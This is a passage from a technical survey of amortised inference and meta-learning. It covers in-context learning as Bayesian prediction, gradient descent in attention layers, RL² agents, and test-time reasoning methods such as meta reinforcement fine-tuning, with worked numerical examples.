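So far each query has been a single observation. In meta-learning the query comes with a dataset, and the quantity to infer is whatever distinguishes this task from others. Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Amortized Inference* (the same main title as Marino and colleagues' paper), write the prediction as

$$\hat y=f\big(x,\,g(D)\big)$$

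Here D is the task's dataset and x is now a new input that needs a prediction. The function g turns D into a state, and f uses that state to make the prediction.

Suppose the tasks are to predict how objects fall on different planets. With a parametric method, someone supplies the equations of motion as f, and the system learns a g that estimates each planet's gravity. In an implicit method, g does almost nothing, and a trained f predicts directly from the recorded falls and the new query, without outputting a value for gravity. An explicit method learns both f and g, so it has to learn the equations and a compact description of each planet together.

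| Method | What g does | State it produces | What the outer loop learns | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | Runs gradient descent | Weights | The starting weights | Parametric |
| Learned optimiser | Applies a network's updates repeatedly, using gradients | Weights | The update network | Parametric |
| Hypernetwork | Reads the examples and outputs another network's weights | Weights | The network that writes the weights | Parametric |
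| In-context learning | Passes on the examples, or a sample of them | The examples | The predictor f | Implicit |
| Neural process | Summarises the examples | A short vector | Both g and f | Explicit |

Vetcha and colleagues' adapter generator is a hypernetwork, and its later refinement stage makes it semi-amortised at the level of tasks.

Mittal and colleagues built versions of all three classes that work through a dataset in batches of up to 100 examples, improving the state or the prediction with each batch. They trained each step only for its immediate benefit, without differentiating through earlier steps as Kim and colleagues did. Each MNIST task scrambled the pixels with a random transformation and randomly relabelled the digits, so the model had to work out the task from its examples. The implicit model misclassified 24.9% of new images after one step, 12.4% after five and 9.7% after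 ten. On tasks made from ImageNet photographs, its error fell from 43.0% to 12.3% over ten steps.

Each step reads another batch, so these gains come from extra data as well as extra computation. A ten-step model can use ten times as many examples as a one-step model. The effect is clearest in the regression task, which had 100 unknown coefficients. One batch held at most 100 noisy examples, too few to estimate the coefficients accurately, and a parametric model's error fell from 16.3 after one step to 0.3 after ten. The experiments show that batches are an efficient way to use a large dataset. The computation needed for a transformer's attention grows with the square of the input length, so ten separate batches take about a tenth of the computation of one input ten times as long. The experiments do not show how much a model gains from more computation on the same examples.

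More steps sometimes made no difference or did harm:

- The implicit model trained on ImageNet had an error of 19.4% on CIFAR-10 after one step, 15.0% after five and 15.9% after ten.
- On one test of inferring the order of causes among 20 variables, under conditions unlike those in training, the error fell from 0.51 to 0.33 after five steps and then rose to 0.61 after ten.
- An explicit model that used both examples and gradients on MNIST went from 72.5% to 67.1% and then to 75.1%.
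- A parametric model that used only examples on ImageNet started at 90.8% and was at 93.2% after ten steps.

Greedy training may be partly responsible, since a step that helps immediately can leave a worse position for the next one.

No class of model was best on every task. After ten steps on the regression task, the parametric model, which had the correct linear form built in, had an error of 0.3, compared with 4.7 for the implicit model. On MNIST, the parametric model's best error was 32.0%, compared with 9.7% for the implicit model, because a linear predictor suits that problem less well. The explicit models mostly did worse than the parametric ones, although in principle they can express every solution that a parametric model can. Mittal and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training f and g together, since each has to keep adjusting to changes in the other.

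In a comparison of running times, MAML reached a loss of 44.7 after 100 gradient steps, which took about 0.4 seconds, while one pass of an amortised model reached about 16 in 0.05 seconds. These times exclude training.

### Is the split between f and g real?

Different choices of f and g can produce the same predictions. For example, g could pass on the raw dataset and leave all its computation to f. Mittal and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that g cannot do all of f's work because it never sees the query. They assign to g all computation that does not depend on the query, and the rest to f. Without such a convention, the distinction between parametric and implicit methods might seem arbitrary.

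Under this convention, anything in g can run once per task and serve every later query. But the convention does not always agree with Mittal and colleagues' own classification. They describe in-context learning as having a g that merely passes the examples on. In a language model that reads from left to right, the activations for a set of examples cannot depend on a question that comes after them, so the convention, applied strictly, would put the processing of those examples in g. If the question came first, the same processing would belong to f.

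Yao and colleagues prove that adapting parameters explicitly is mathematically equivalent to adapting implicitly inside a fixed model when the features are fixed, the final prediction is linear and the loss is squared error. In this simple case, both reduce to kernel ridge regression, a standard method that predicts from similarity to past examples. The classes are more useful for describing which results a system can store and reuse than for distinguishing fundamentally different kinds of learning.

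### Amortisation, meta-learning and long reasoning

Amortisation and meta-learning are the same thing when the computation moved into training is a learning procedure. For example, a hypernetwork reads a task's examples and outputs a fitted model in one pass. In-context learning is another case, and on one account it approximates Bayesian prediction.

Amortised inference and meta-learning can each occur without much of the other. A VAE's encoder amortises inference, but it does so for a single generative model, and encoding an image does not adapt it to a new task. MAML is a meta-learning method, but it still runs an optimisation for each task and amortises only the choice of starting point. Mittal and colleagues say that all meta-learning relies on some form of amortisation, which is true if a shared starting point counts. Amortisation is then a matter of degree, and it is more useful to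 ask which part of the computation still runs for each task.

The same question applies to language models that write out long reasoning before they answer. In *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), DatologyAI, a company that curates training data, calls this un-amortised inference because the model repeats the deliberation for every query. It means the term as an analogy, not in the technical Bayesian sense. The company trained models on concise, correct answers to questions about images. Its four-billion-weight model averaged about 30 tokens per response and 69.1% accuracy on 20 benchmarks. Qwen3.5-4B, a reasoning model of the same size, averaged 1,284 tokens and 70.4%. By the company's formula, the two models used about 2.4 × 10¹¹ and 10¹³ FLOP per response, respectively.

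Each model got some questions right that the other got wrong, so the short answers are not simply the long reasoning compressed. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of amortising, because the two models were trained differently.

Long reasoning is un-amortised in the sense that its intermediate results are used for one query and then discarded, so answering the same question again takes just as much computation. But the skill of reasoning is amortised, because the model learned during training which steps tend to help, much as Marino and colleagues' network learned how to update λ. Only the run itself must still be computed for each query. Training a model to give directly the answers it once reached by long search would amortise part of the run as well.

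The amortisation gap is harder to define for a language model than for a VAE. Cremer and colleagues could compute an objective for each image and use it to compare the encoder's output with the best distribution in a known family. A language model answering an open question usually has no such objective, and nobody knows the best answer that unlimited reasoning would reach. The difference in accuracy between the model's direct answers and its reasoned ones measures only how much that particular reasoning procedure helps.

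## Adapting to the context while the weights stay fixed

A language model's ability to learn from the examples in a prompt has to come from training. Next-token training uses the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Let c be the context so far, p(y|c) the frequency with which token y follows c in the training data, and q(y|c) the model's prediction. The average log loss after context c is

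$$-\sum_y p(y\mid c)\log q(y\mid c)=H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

H(p), the entropy of p, does not depend on the model. The KL term is zero only when q equals p, so the best possible predictor reproduces p(y|c) exactly.

Now suppose that a hidden task τ generated each training sequence. The rules of probability then give

$$p(y\mid c)=\sum_\tau p(y\mid \tau,c)\,p(\tau\mid c),\qquad p(\tau\mid c)\propto p(c\mid\tau)\,p(\tau)$$

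This is the posterior predictive, the average of the predictions for every possible task, weighted by each task's probability given the context. The loss has no term for the task, but a model that minimises it has to predict as if it were working out the task from the context.

*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss et al., 2025) describes the training loop behind this result. Each iteration draws a task, generates a sequence from it, takes a gradient step on the log loss and clears the network's memory. If the network is flexible enough and training converges, the inner loop is approximately Bayesian inference.

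### Two coins

Suppose every training sequence consists of flips of one coin, whose probability of heads is either 0.8 or 0.2, with equal chances. Two heads in a row have probability 0.64 with the 0.8 coin and 0.04 with the 0.2 coin. After two heads, the probability that this is the 0.8 coin is therefore 0.64/0.68, or about 0.941, and the best prediction for a third head is

$$0.941\times0.8+0.059\times0.2\approx0.765$$

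Now give the same predictor a fair coin. Its prediction depends only on d, the number of heads so far minus the number of tails:

$$P(\text{heads})=0.2+0.6\,\frac{4^{d}}{1+4^{d}}$$

The prediction is 0.5 when heads and tails are equal, and already 0.798 when heads lead by four. A fair coin's lead drifts further from zero as the flips accumulate, but it keeps returning to zero and changing sign, so the prediction swings between values near 0.8 and values near 0.2. After 100 flips, there is about a 76% chance that the lead is at least four in one direction, which puts the prediction within 0.003 of 0.8 or 0.2. The prediction never settles at 0.5, however many flips there are, because the posterior can only move weight between the two biases that training included.

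If training had covered coins of every bias from 0 to 1 equally, the best prediction after h heads in n flips would be (h+1)/(n+2), known as Laplace's rule. After two heads this gives 0.75, close enough to the two-coin answer that a short test would hardly distinguish the two predictors, but on a fair coin it settles at 0.5.

A real network trained on the two coins might not follow the formula on a fair coin, because sequences like a fair coin's would almost never appear in its training data. The chance of exactly 50 heads in 100 flips of either training coin is about 2 in 100 billion.

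Genewein and colleagues ran the experiment the other way round. They trained a small transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network, on coins of every bias, then looked for a prefix that would specialise them. When the target was a single coin with bias 0.2, a "soft" prefix of six vectors, tuned by gradient descent, made the predictions optimal. The best of all 64 possible sequences of six flips did not. (Five tails and a head, for instance, only bring Laplace's rule to 0.25.)

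When the target was the two-coin mixture, no prefix worked, even one with 25 vectors. Under a uniform prior, any sequence of flips produces a posterior with a single peak, but matching the mixture requires two. This argument does not strictly cover soft prefixes, which are not sequences of flips, but they failed too. Fine-tuning all the weights worked in both networks, and LoRA worked in the transformer. A prompt can select a task from the training distribution, but it may be unable to replace that distribution with another.

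### Comparisons with exact Bayesian answers

Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, separate the error of an in-context learner into two parts. Let f be the quantity to predict, M the model's prediction and M_Bayes the posterior mean. Under squared error,

$$\mathbb{E}(M-f)^2=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}(M-M_{\text{Bayes}})^2}_{\text{Bayes gap}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Var}(f\mid c)}_{\text{posterior variance}}$$

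The Bayes gap measures how far the network falls short of exact inference, much like the gaps of amortised inference, and better training can reduce it. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that remains even with exact inference, and only more context can reduce it. If f is the bias of the coin in the two-coin example, the posterior variance is 0.09 before any flips, 0.020 after two heads and 0.0014 after four.

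Wakayama and Suzuki prove an upper bound on the Bayes gap for a simplified transformer that gives every example equal weight. This bound falls as the number of training prompts N and their length p increase, mainly through the product pN. They tested this with a standard GPT-2 design on a mixture of linear and non-linear regression problems, for which they could compute the exact Bayesian answer. A formula using both N and p explained 91% of the variation in the measured gap, compared with 3% for a formula using only N and 2% for one using only p. Because the experiments varied both quantities, a formula that ignored one was likely to do badly, so the comparison does little to confirm the exact rate. Wakayama and Suzuki also treat it as support for only the general pattern.

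They also prove that the extra error from not knowing which type of problem the prompt contains shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. In the experiments, after only a few examples, a well-trained transformer came close to matching a Bayesian predictor that was given the type in advance. The first examples mostly identify the type of problem, and later ones narrow down its details.

In the coin example and these experiments, the prior is fixed in the weights. Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026), in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, moved part of it into the context. Before the target problem, their transformer received 20 other datasets of 50 points each, all from problems with the same prior. In linear regression with eight inputs, the prior's mean ranged from −8 to 8 across episodes. The network's predictions nearly matched those of a hierarchical Bayesian method that was given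 the same data plus the correct form of the model. A network without the 20 datasets did worse, especially when the prior's mean fell outside the training range.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the network was instead treating the extra datasets as more data about the target. They held five target points fixed and changed only the earlier datasets. The network's predictions were much closer to those of a Bayesian who knew the true prior than to those of one who pooled all the datasets.

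The extra datasets also helped to predict real air temperatures. Adding two of them lowered the log loss on 2020 data from −2.00 to −2.31 (lower is better, and the loss can be negative for continuous quantities). But when the training data came from the first half of 2019 and the test data from the second half, adding them raised the loss from −0.39 to 7.13. The extra datasets had seemed to help on data from the last two weeks of the first half, so someone relying on an ordinary validation test would have chosen to use them.

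### Does ordinary text contain tasks?

In all these experiments, researchers trained models on a distribution of tasks they had chosen. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that real language models learn from natural text, which does not consist of neat lists of inputs and answers. In-context learning might work differently depending on which kind of training produced it.

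This objection doesn't affect the posterior-predictive argument, which doesn't depend on a list of tasks. The best predictor of any training text matches that text's conditional frequencies. If hidden facts such as the language, topic or format shape a document, matching those frequencies involves inference about those facts.

The argument is so general that it predicts little about a particular language model. With two coins we can write down the prior and work out what will happen on a fair coin, but nobody can do this for web text, and almost any behaviour would be consistent with some prior. Genewein and colleagues accept that the distribution is unknown, and that limited capacity, limited data, imperfect training and unfamiliar inputs can keep a model from reaching the Bayesian ideal.

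Chan and colleagues (2022) found that small transformers learned in context when items in their training data came in bursts and belonged to many classes, including many rare ones. Words in natural text have both properties. A name that is rare overall may appear ten times on one page, so a model can predict the text better by looking back at how the page used the name.

Brown and colleagues left open whether a prompt teaches a model a task or only reminds it of one. *Learning without training* (2025) cites a finding that replacing the labels in a prompt's examples with random ones does not greatly reduce performance, which suggests that the prompt reminds the model of a task it already knows. The cipher experiment of Fang and colleagues, where the rule existed only in the prompt, showed a modest amount of learning. In Bayesian terms, teaching and reminding are the same operation with different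 priors. A few examples can select a task when the prior favours a few familiar ones, but the examples have to supply the details when the prior is spread over a broad family of tasks.

### Gradient descent inside the forward pass

The Bayesian account describes which predictions a trained model should make, but not how it computes them. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) proposed a mechanism. In an attention layer, each token produces a query, a key and a value. The layer compares one token's query with the other tokens' keys, then adds up those tokens' values in proportion to how well each token's key matches the query. Standard attention first uses a function called softmax to convert the match scores into positive weights that sum to one. The paper used linear attention, which leaves out that conversion.

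Suppose the prompt contains N examples of a linear rule, each stored in one token as a pair (xᵢ, yᵢ), followed by a new input x. A linear model with weights W, starting at zero, takes one gradient step of size η on the average squared error (with the usual factor of one half). Its prediction for x is then

$$\hat y=\Delta W\,x=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\,(x_i\cdot x)$$

An attention layer can compute the same sum. The query is x, the keys are the xᵢ, the values are the yᵢ, and the layer's output matrix multiplies by η/N. The network's own weights stay fixed, and the layer never computes the updated W explicitly. The layer also subtracts the new prediction from each example's y, so the next layer can take another step using the remaining error.

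For example, let the rule be y = 2x, with examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), a new input of 3, and η = 0.2. The first layer gives 0.1 × (2×1 + 4×2) × 3 = 3. The unexplained parts of the two examples are now 1 and 2, so the second layer adds 0.1 × (1×1 + 2×2) × 3 = 1.5, for a prediction of 4.5. A third layer raises the prediction to 5.25. Each layer halves the remaining distance to the correct answer, 6.

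The construction shows only that suitable weights exist, so von Oswald and colleagues tested whether training produces them. They trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems with ten inputs and ten examples. Its loss matched that of one gradient step with the best step size, and its predictions were almost identical. The loss stayed the same when they interpolated between the trained and constructed weights. The match also held for inputs on a different scale from those in training. In this case, the outer loop learned both gradient descent and the step size.

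With more layers, the trained networks did better than plain gradient descent by learning to correct for the curvature of the loss. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a related proof by Ahn and colleagues that, with the best weights, one layer carries out a "preconditioned" step, which moves further in some directions than in others. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that full transformers converge even faster, at a rate similar to that of methods that use both slope and curvature.

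Akyürek and colleagues (2022) had independently reached a similar conclusion, with a more complicated construction that needs several layers for one step of gradient descent. Shen and colleagues report that the smaller networks in that study behaved like gradient descent, while the larger ones matched the least-squares solution. This fits the Bayesian account. For linear problems with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the posterior mean is the ridge-regression solution (least squares with a penalty on large weights), which gradient descent can calculate.

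### Do language models work this way?

Shen and colleagues argue that we can infer little about language models from evidence on regression networks. They also compared the constructed weights with those of LLaMA-7B, an open model with seven billion weights. At that size, more than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed key and query matrices would be zero, while the real matrices are much denser. This difference is a weak objection, because only certain products of the matrices have to match the construction. Rotating the keys and queries together would fill in many of the zeros without changing any prediction.

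Their behavioural tests are more persuasive. They gave LLaMA-7B up to eight examples from four text-classification datasets, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data, and compared its ten most probable next tokens. These tokens overlapped less between fine-tuning and prompting than between two prompts with the same examples in different orders. Prompting was also more accurate in most settings. After fine-tuning on eight examples, the model classified 42% of news articles correctly, and it took 512 examples to reach 69%.

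These results are evidence against the idea that a prompt has the same effect as fine-tuning the model on the prompt's contents. They do not rule out that the model performs gradient descent on a small model represented in its activations, as the construction describes. Shen and colleagues approximated that case by fine-tuning one matrix in a single layer, but acknowledged that they could not search all the possibilities.

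They also found that LLaMA-7B's predictions depended on the order of the examples more than they did under common variants of gradient descent. Ordinary gradient descent on the whole set ignores order, and so does the exact Bayesian predictor when the examples are independent, so this result counts against both accounts as literal descriptions. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) treats the effect of order as a departure of real networks from the Bayesian ideal.

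*Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) extends the gradient-descent account and proposes that softmax attention may learn to classify by gradient descent on a kernel, a measure of similarity between inputs. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) challenges the account and cites evidence that transformers trained on in-context least squares fail when the distribution of prompts changes, whereas a true least-squares procedure would not.

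In actual language models, the better-supported mechanism looks more like identifying a task. *When Context Sticks* (2026) summarises experiments by Yin and Steinhardt, who compared two kinds of attention head (the parallel units in an attention layer). Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Function-vector heads carry a compact representation of the task. In larger models, learning from a few examples depended mainly on the function-vector heads, though induction heads may appear first during training. A compact task representation is compatible with Bayesian inference and does not require the network to take gradient steps.

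### When a model learns and when it memorises

With only two training coins, the best predictor memorises them, which doesn't equip it to handle new coins. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) measured how many training tasks a model needs before it can handle new ones. They trained transformers on a fixed set of M linear rules and tested them on new rules. Each rule had eight coefficients, and a prompt held up to 16 noisy examples.

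Two exact predictors served as references. The memorising predictor averages the M training rules, weighting each by how well it fits the prompt, and has the lowest possible training loss. The general predictor is ridge regression, which is best when the rule is drawn from the full Gaussian distribution.

With up to about 64 rules, the transformer matched the memorising predictor and did badly on new rules. As the number of rules grew, it moved towards ridge regression much faster than the memorising predictor did. With the set of rules fixed, training on more sequences per rule made the transformer more like the memorising predictor below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 rules, and more like ridge regression above it.

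So above the threshold, the model learned new tasks because it did not fully minimise its training loss. This is what "non-Bayesian" means in the title, although the predictions were close to Bayesian for a much broader prior than the rules in the training set. A derivation that assumes perfect minimisation cannot explain this result, so what the network can easily represent must matter too.

Limited storage is one plausible reason the networks stopped memorising. Memorising 32,768 rules takes more than 260,000 coefficients, while ridge regression uses the same formula for any number of rules. This explanation also fits the findings that larger networks needed more rules before they stopped memorising, and that weight decay, which penalises large weights, reduced the number needed. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) develops a similar account, in which a network's strategy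 is a rational response to its training conditions.

In-context learning can also appear and then fade. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks on images of 1,600 handwritten characters. Each sequence contained eight labelled images and a ninth whose label the network had to predict. Three of the eight always showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could copy their label. Each character also kept one label throughout training, so the network could instead memorise it.

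To see which method the network was using, Singh and colleagues gave the characters in a test sequence random new labels, so the network couldn't rely on labels it had memorized. Accuracy on this test rose above chance early in training and later fell back, while the training loss continued to fall. Earlier experiments had stopped at 500,000 steps, before the peak, whereas they ran most of theirs for 50 million.

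Deeper networks also lost the ability to learn in context. Having more characters slowed the decline, as did a moderately skewed distribution, in which some characters were common and many were rare. With an extremely skewed distribution, in-context learning never appeared. Strong enough weight decay seemed to stop the decline, so in both this experiment and the regression one, penalising large weights favoured in-context learning over memorisation.

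Singh and colleagues suggest that the two methods compete for space in the network. *Strategy coopetition explains the emergence and transience of in-context learning* (2025), by several of the same researchers, adds that the methods also cooperate. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) likewise attributes in-context learning to several mechanisms.

It is unclear how far this applies to large language models. The experiment used the same 32,000 images for millions of steps, and a model could solve the whole training task by memorising. Web text keeps introducing new names and problems that a model can't have memorised. The risk seems greatest when developers train a small model for a very long time on repeated data, and a falling training loss would not reveal the problem.

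### The same facts in the prompt or in the weights

A developer can give a model new information by putting it in the prompt or by fine-tuning the model on it. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, using the same facts for both. They invented these facts or took them from fictional datasets so that the model could not already know them. Most of the tests used Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model.

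One dataset described fictional celebrities, with the name before the description ("Daphne Barrington is the director of..."). The test gave the model a description and asked it to choose the matching name. The model was almost always right when the whole dataset was in the prompt, but after fine-tuning on the dataset, its accuracy was near zero, well below chance. The fine-tuned model always chose names that had come after a description in training, whereas the correct name had appeared only before its description.

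The advantage of the prompt was smaller on other tests:

- On simple comparisons between made-up creatures, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", the prompt was still better at reversals, but by less.
- On syllogisms, fine-tuning did better than chance, perhaps through word associations, and the prompt did much better.
- In a connected body of facts about 110 renamed categories of animals and objects, fine-tuning managed some reversals, possibly because other facts gave the model another route to the answer.
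- When training gave only one fact about a category, its parent category, both methods struggled to infer the rest.

For the largest datasets, the prompt contained only an eighth of the documents, because longer contexts confused the model. It usually did better anyway, though many of the documents repeated the same facts.

Fan argues that learning from a prompt and fine-tuning approximate the same Bayesian predictor. That describes an ideal limit, but these tests show that the two can behave very differently with a finite model and a small dataset. The model has access to a fact in the prompt while it answers a question, so it can use the fact in either direction. Gradient steps on "A is B" raise the probability of B after A, but the loss has no term for predicting A after B.

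Lampinen and colleagues largely removed the difference by changing the fine-tuning data. They had a language model read the dataset in context and write rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, then added these to the training set. Fine-tuning on the larger set did about as well as the prompt on the celebrity test, and better on many of the other tests. The original documents already implied all of the added statements, so the gain came from inferring them before training, which took extra computation.

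## Reasoning and search as learned adaptation

In the cases so far, someone else chose the examples that the inner loop learned from, but a system that learns by acting has to gather its own. Reinforcement learning trains such a system by rewarding it for what its actions achieve. This slow process can produce a network that runs its own fast learning procedure, as Duan, Schulman and colleagues showed in *RL²* (2016) and Jane Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues at DeepMind showed in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (2016).

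Both groups used recurrent networks, which carry their activations forward from one step to the next. A round of RL² training goes as follows:

1. Draw an environment, such as a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, and clear the network's activations.
2. Let the network act in it for several episodes. At each step the network receives the new observation, its own last action, the reward for that action and a signal that marks the end of an episode.
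3. Keep the activations from one episode to the next.
4. Adjust the weights with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, so that the total reward over all the episodes rises.

A trained network can improve from one episode to the next while its weights stay frozen. Duan and colleagues' network navigated mazes by sight and, on average, took shorter routes to the target in the second episode than in the first.

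Because the outer loop counts the reward from every episode, it can favour actions that earn little now but reveal something useful. Jane Wang and colleagues tested this with eleven slot machines. One of the first ten paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh paid at most 1, but its payout indicated which machine paid 5. Over five pulls, trying the first ten machines one by one earns 11 on average, while starting with the eleventh earns about 20.5. The trained network learned to start with the eleventh. Hoppmann and Scholz point out that an agent's actions influence which data it collects, so the outer objective has to include cumulative reward explicitly.

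DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team (2023) scaled the method up in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. They trained a transformer agent with a long memory in a simulated 3D world that can generate a vast number of tasks. An automated curriculum kept selecting tasks of suitable difficulty. The team then fixed the weights and gave the agent up to 13 attempts at tasks it had never seen. Its scores rose with the number of attempts, which good general tactics alone would not explain, since they would help equally on the first attempt. On a set of hand-built tasks, it adapted about as quickly as human players. In one of these tasks, the player had to make a black cube by bringing the right pair of objects together. The wrong pair vanished when combined, and the player could find out which pair worked only by trying.

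### Reasoning text as the fast state

Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, fit the same scheme. Each problem is a task, reinforcement learning across many problems with checkable answers is the outer loop, and the text written so far serves the same function as the recurrent network's activations. If one approach leads to a contradiction and the model switches to another, the failed attempt stays in the context and can inform the next one.

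The main difference is that the RL² network receives a reward after every action, at inference as well as in training, while a model working on a closed maths problem without tools receives no feedback at inference. Further computation can in principle reach the answer, as with the prime factors of 8,633, but the model has to judge its own attempts because the inner loop lacks the answer key that the outer loop used in training.

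An agent that can interact with the world is closer to the original case. Suppose one of 1,024 configuration files crashes a server, and an agent can load any group of them and see whether the server crashes. By halving the set of suspect files with each test, it can find the file in ten tests. Without the tests, it could not identify the file by reasoning unless the files contained a clue. The agent still needs good reasoning to choose tests that split the possibilities evenly, but it learns which file is at fault from how the server responds.

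A proof checker does not fit neatly into either of these cases. Its verdict follows from the proof, so strictly speaking the checker only adds computation. But a model that often misjudges its own proofs can learn as much from that verdict as from an experiment.

### Many attempts at one problem

The simplest search doesn't need any memory. The model attempts the same problem k times, independently, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the probability that at least one succeeds is

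$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

With p = 0.05, pass@k is 5% for one attempt, 64% for 20 and 99.4% for 100. The formula applies to each problem separately, so using a benchmark's average success rate in it can greatly overestimate pass@k. If p is 0.1 on half the problems and zero on the rest, the average is still 0.05, but pass@k can never exceed 50%.

A high pass@k is useful only if something can pick out the correct attempt. Software tests or a proof checker may be able to do this. Otherwise, one can take a majority vote over the final answers (maj@k), which works when the errors are spread across many different answers. If 40% of attempts give the right answer and no wrong answer gets more than 10%, a large vote will almost always be right. But if 45% give the same wrong answer, adding more votes makes that answer more likely to win.

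A model can build on its earlier attempts within a single long trace, but not across independent attempts, so one would expect a long trace to beat voting for the same number of tokens. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*. They used a 32-billion-weight model that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. They divided the model's reasoning into episodes, here meaning stretches of thought uninterrupted by words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". Then they cut the reasoning off after a given number of episodes, told the model that it had thought long enough, and made it answer from the reasoning it had done so far.

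On competition maths problems where the model wrote 6 to 10 episodes, accuracy rose steadily with each one. On problems where it wrote 41 to 45, further episodes often added nothing and sometimes lowered accuracy. Stopping earlier and voting over several quick answers gave higher accuracy for the same compute. The long traces probably belong to harder problems, which would explain low accuracy but not why voting helped on those same problems. The model could have produced several answers and voted on them within one long trace, since that requires no new knowledge, but training had not taught it to use its tokens this way.

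A non-reasoning model that answered directly up to 32 times also did better than long reasoning traces. I give this comparison less weight because Qu and colleagues scored the direct model by pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, while the reasoning model had to settle on an answer.

### Regret and the progress reward

The usual training for reasoning models, outcome-reward training, rewards only the final answer. If a trace ends correctly, every episode in it gets the same credit, including those that went nowhere. Qu and colleagues borrow a measure from reinforcement learning, cumulative regret, that takes the whole path into account:

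$$\text{Regret}_k=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big(J_j^{*}-J_j\big)\Big]$$

Jⱼ is the probability that the model answers correctly if it stops after episode j and gives its best guess. Jⱼ* is the success rate, within a budget of j episodes, of the best model one could make from the same base model. Nobody knows Jⱼ*, so the measurements use 1, as if an ideal solver needed only one episode.

In this invented example, two models start from the same best guess and end equally well.

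| Chance of success if stopped | Before any episode | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | After 5 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady model | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Late model | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3.1 |

Outcome-reward training gives the two models the same reward because both finish at 0.8. A user who can run only three episodes gets a correct answer 70% of the time from one model and 20% from the other.

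Qu and colleagues propose meta reinforcement fine-tuning (MRT), which adds a bonus for progress. Each episode's bonus is Jⱼ − Jⱼ₋₁, the change it makes to the chance of success. The steady model's second episode gets a bonus of 0.2, and the late model's gets none. An episode that contains no better solution can still get a bonus if it makes a correct final guess more likely, for instance by ruling out an approach.

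The bonuses over a whole trace add up to the final chance of success minus the initial chance. This difference is 0.6 for both models, so the total alone could not teach a model to make progress early. MRT's objective avoids this problem by taking the beginning of each trace from the previous version of the model and crediting the next episode only with its own effect. Qu and colleagues estimated that effect in the reinforcement-learning version by cutting a trace at a random episode, then letting half of a set of samples continue reasoning and making the other half answer immediately.

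MRT's progress bonus rewards exploration that leads to a better guess. Other, older meta-learning methods assign reward differently. RL² rewards every episode, which in this setting would push each attempt to be correct in itself. Its variant E-RL² rewards only the last episode, which leaves the earlier exploration unguided.

Qu and colleagues trained two models with 1.5 billion weights and averaged their accuracy over five sets of maths problems. One model went from 54.5% to 55.0% with outcome rewards and to 55.9% with MRT. The other went from 44.9% to 46.0% with outcome rewards and to 47.1% with MRT. MRT's gains were two to three times as large as those from outcome rewards, but they were only 1.4 and 2.2 points. Both models had already been trained with reinforcement learning or on the output of models that had, which left less to gain. A year's AIME, one of the contests used, has 30 problems,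 so one problem changes the score on that contest by 3.3 points.

MRT also needed fewer tokens than outcome-reward training to reach the same accuracy, by a factor of about 1.5. A simple length penalty also reduced token use, but it lowered the first model's average accuracy from 54.5% to 50.8%. When the researchers forced the models to keep reasoning for up to twice the length used in training, MRT still had the lowest regret. Training with MRT takes more compute because every progress estimate requires extra samples, and the researchers did not compare the methods at equal total compute.

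### Is a reasoning trace a series of gradient steps?

*Deciphering Trajectory-Aided LLM Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) connects reasoning to MAML more directly. It treats each token of a reasoning trace as a "pseudo-gradient update" to the weights. The question is the task, the trace is the inner loop, and the loss on the final answer drives the outer loop.

The paper's main proposition is that if a simplified transformer produces some activation from a question and the first token of a trace, there is a different set of weights that would produce the same activation from the question alone. For that one output, reading the token therefore has the same effect as changing the weights. Repeating the argument for each token gives a path through weight space.

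This is true but easy to satisfy, because the network's last operation adds a vector of constants, called a bias. Adding the right difference to that bias reproduces any change the token makes to the activation, with every other weight left alone. This works even for a trace of random words, so the proposition does not show that the implied weight changes follow the gradient of any loss, or that they would help with another question. Von Oswald and colleagues' result for linear regression was stronger, since their construction specified the loss and the step, and trained networks matched it.

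Liu and colleagues also ran QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on AIME problems and measured the probability it assigned to the correct answer at each point in the reasoning trace. This probability tended to rise along the trace. We would expect this of gradient descent, but also of any reasoning that works. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the weights do not change and that the inner loop computes no loss.

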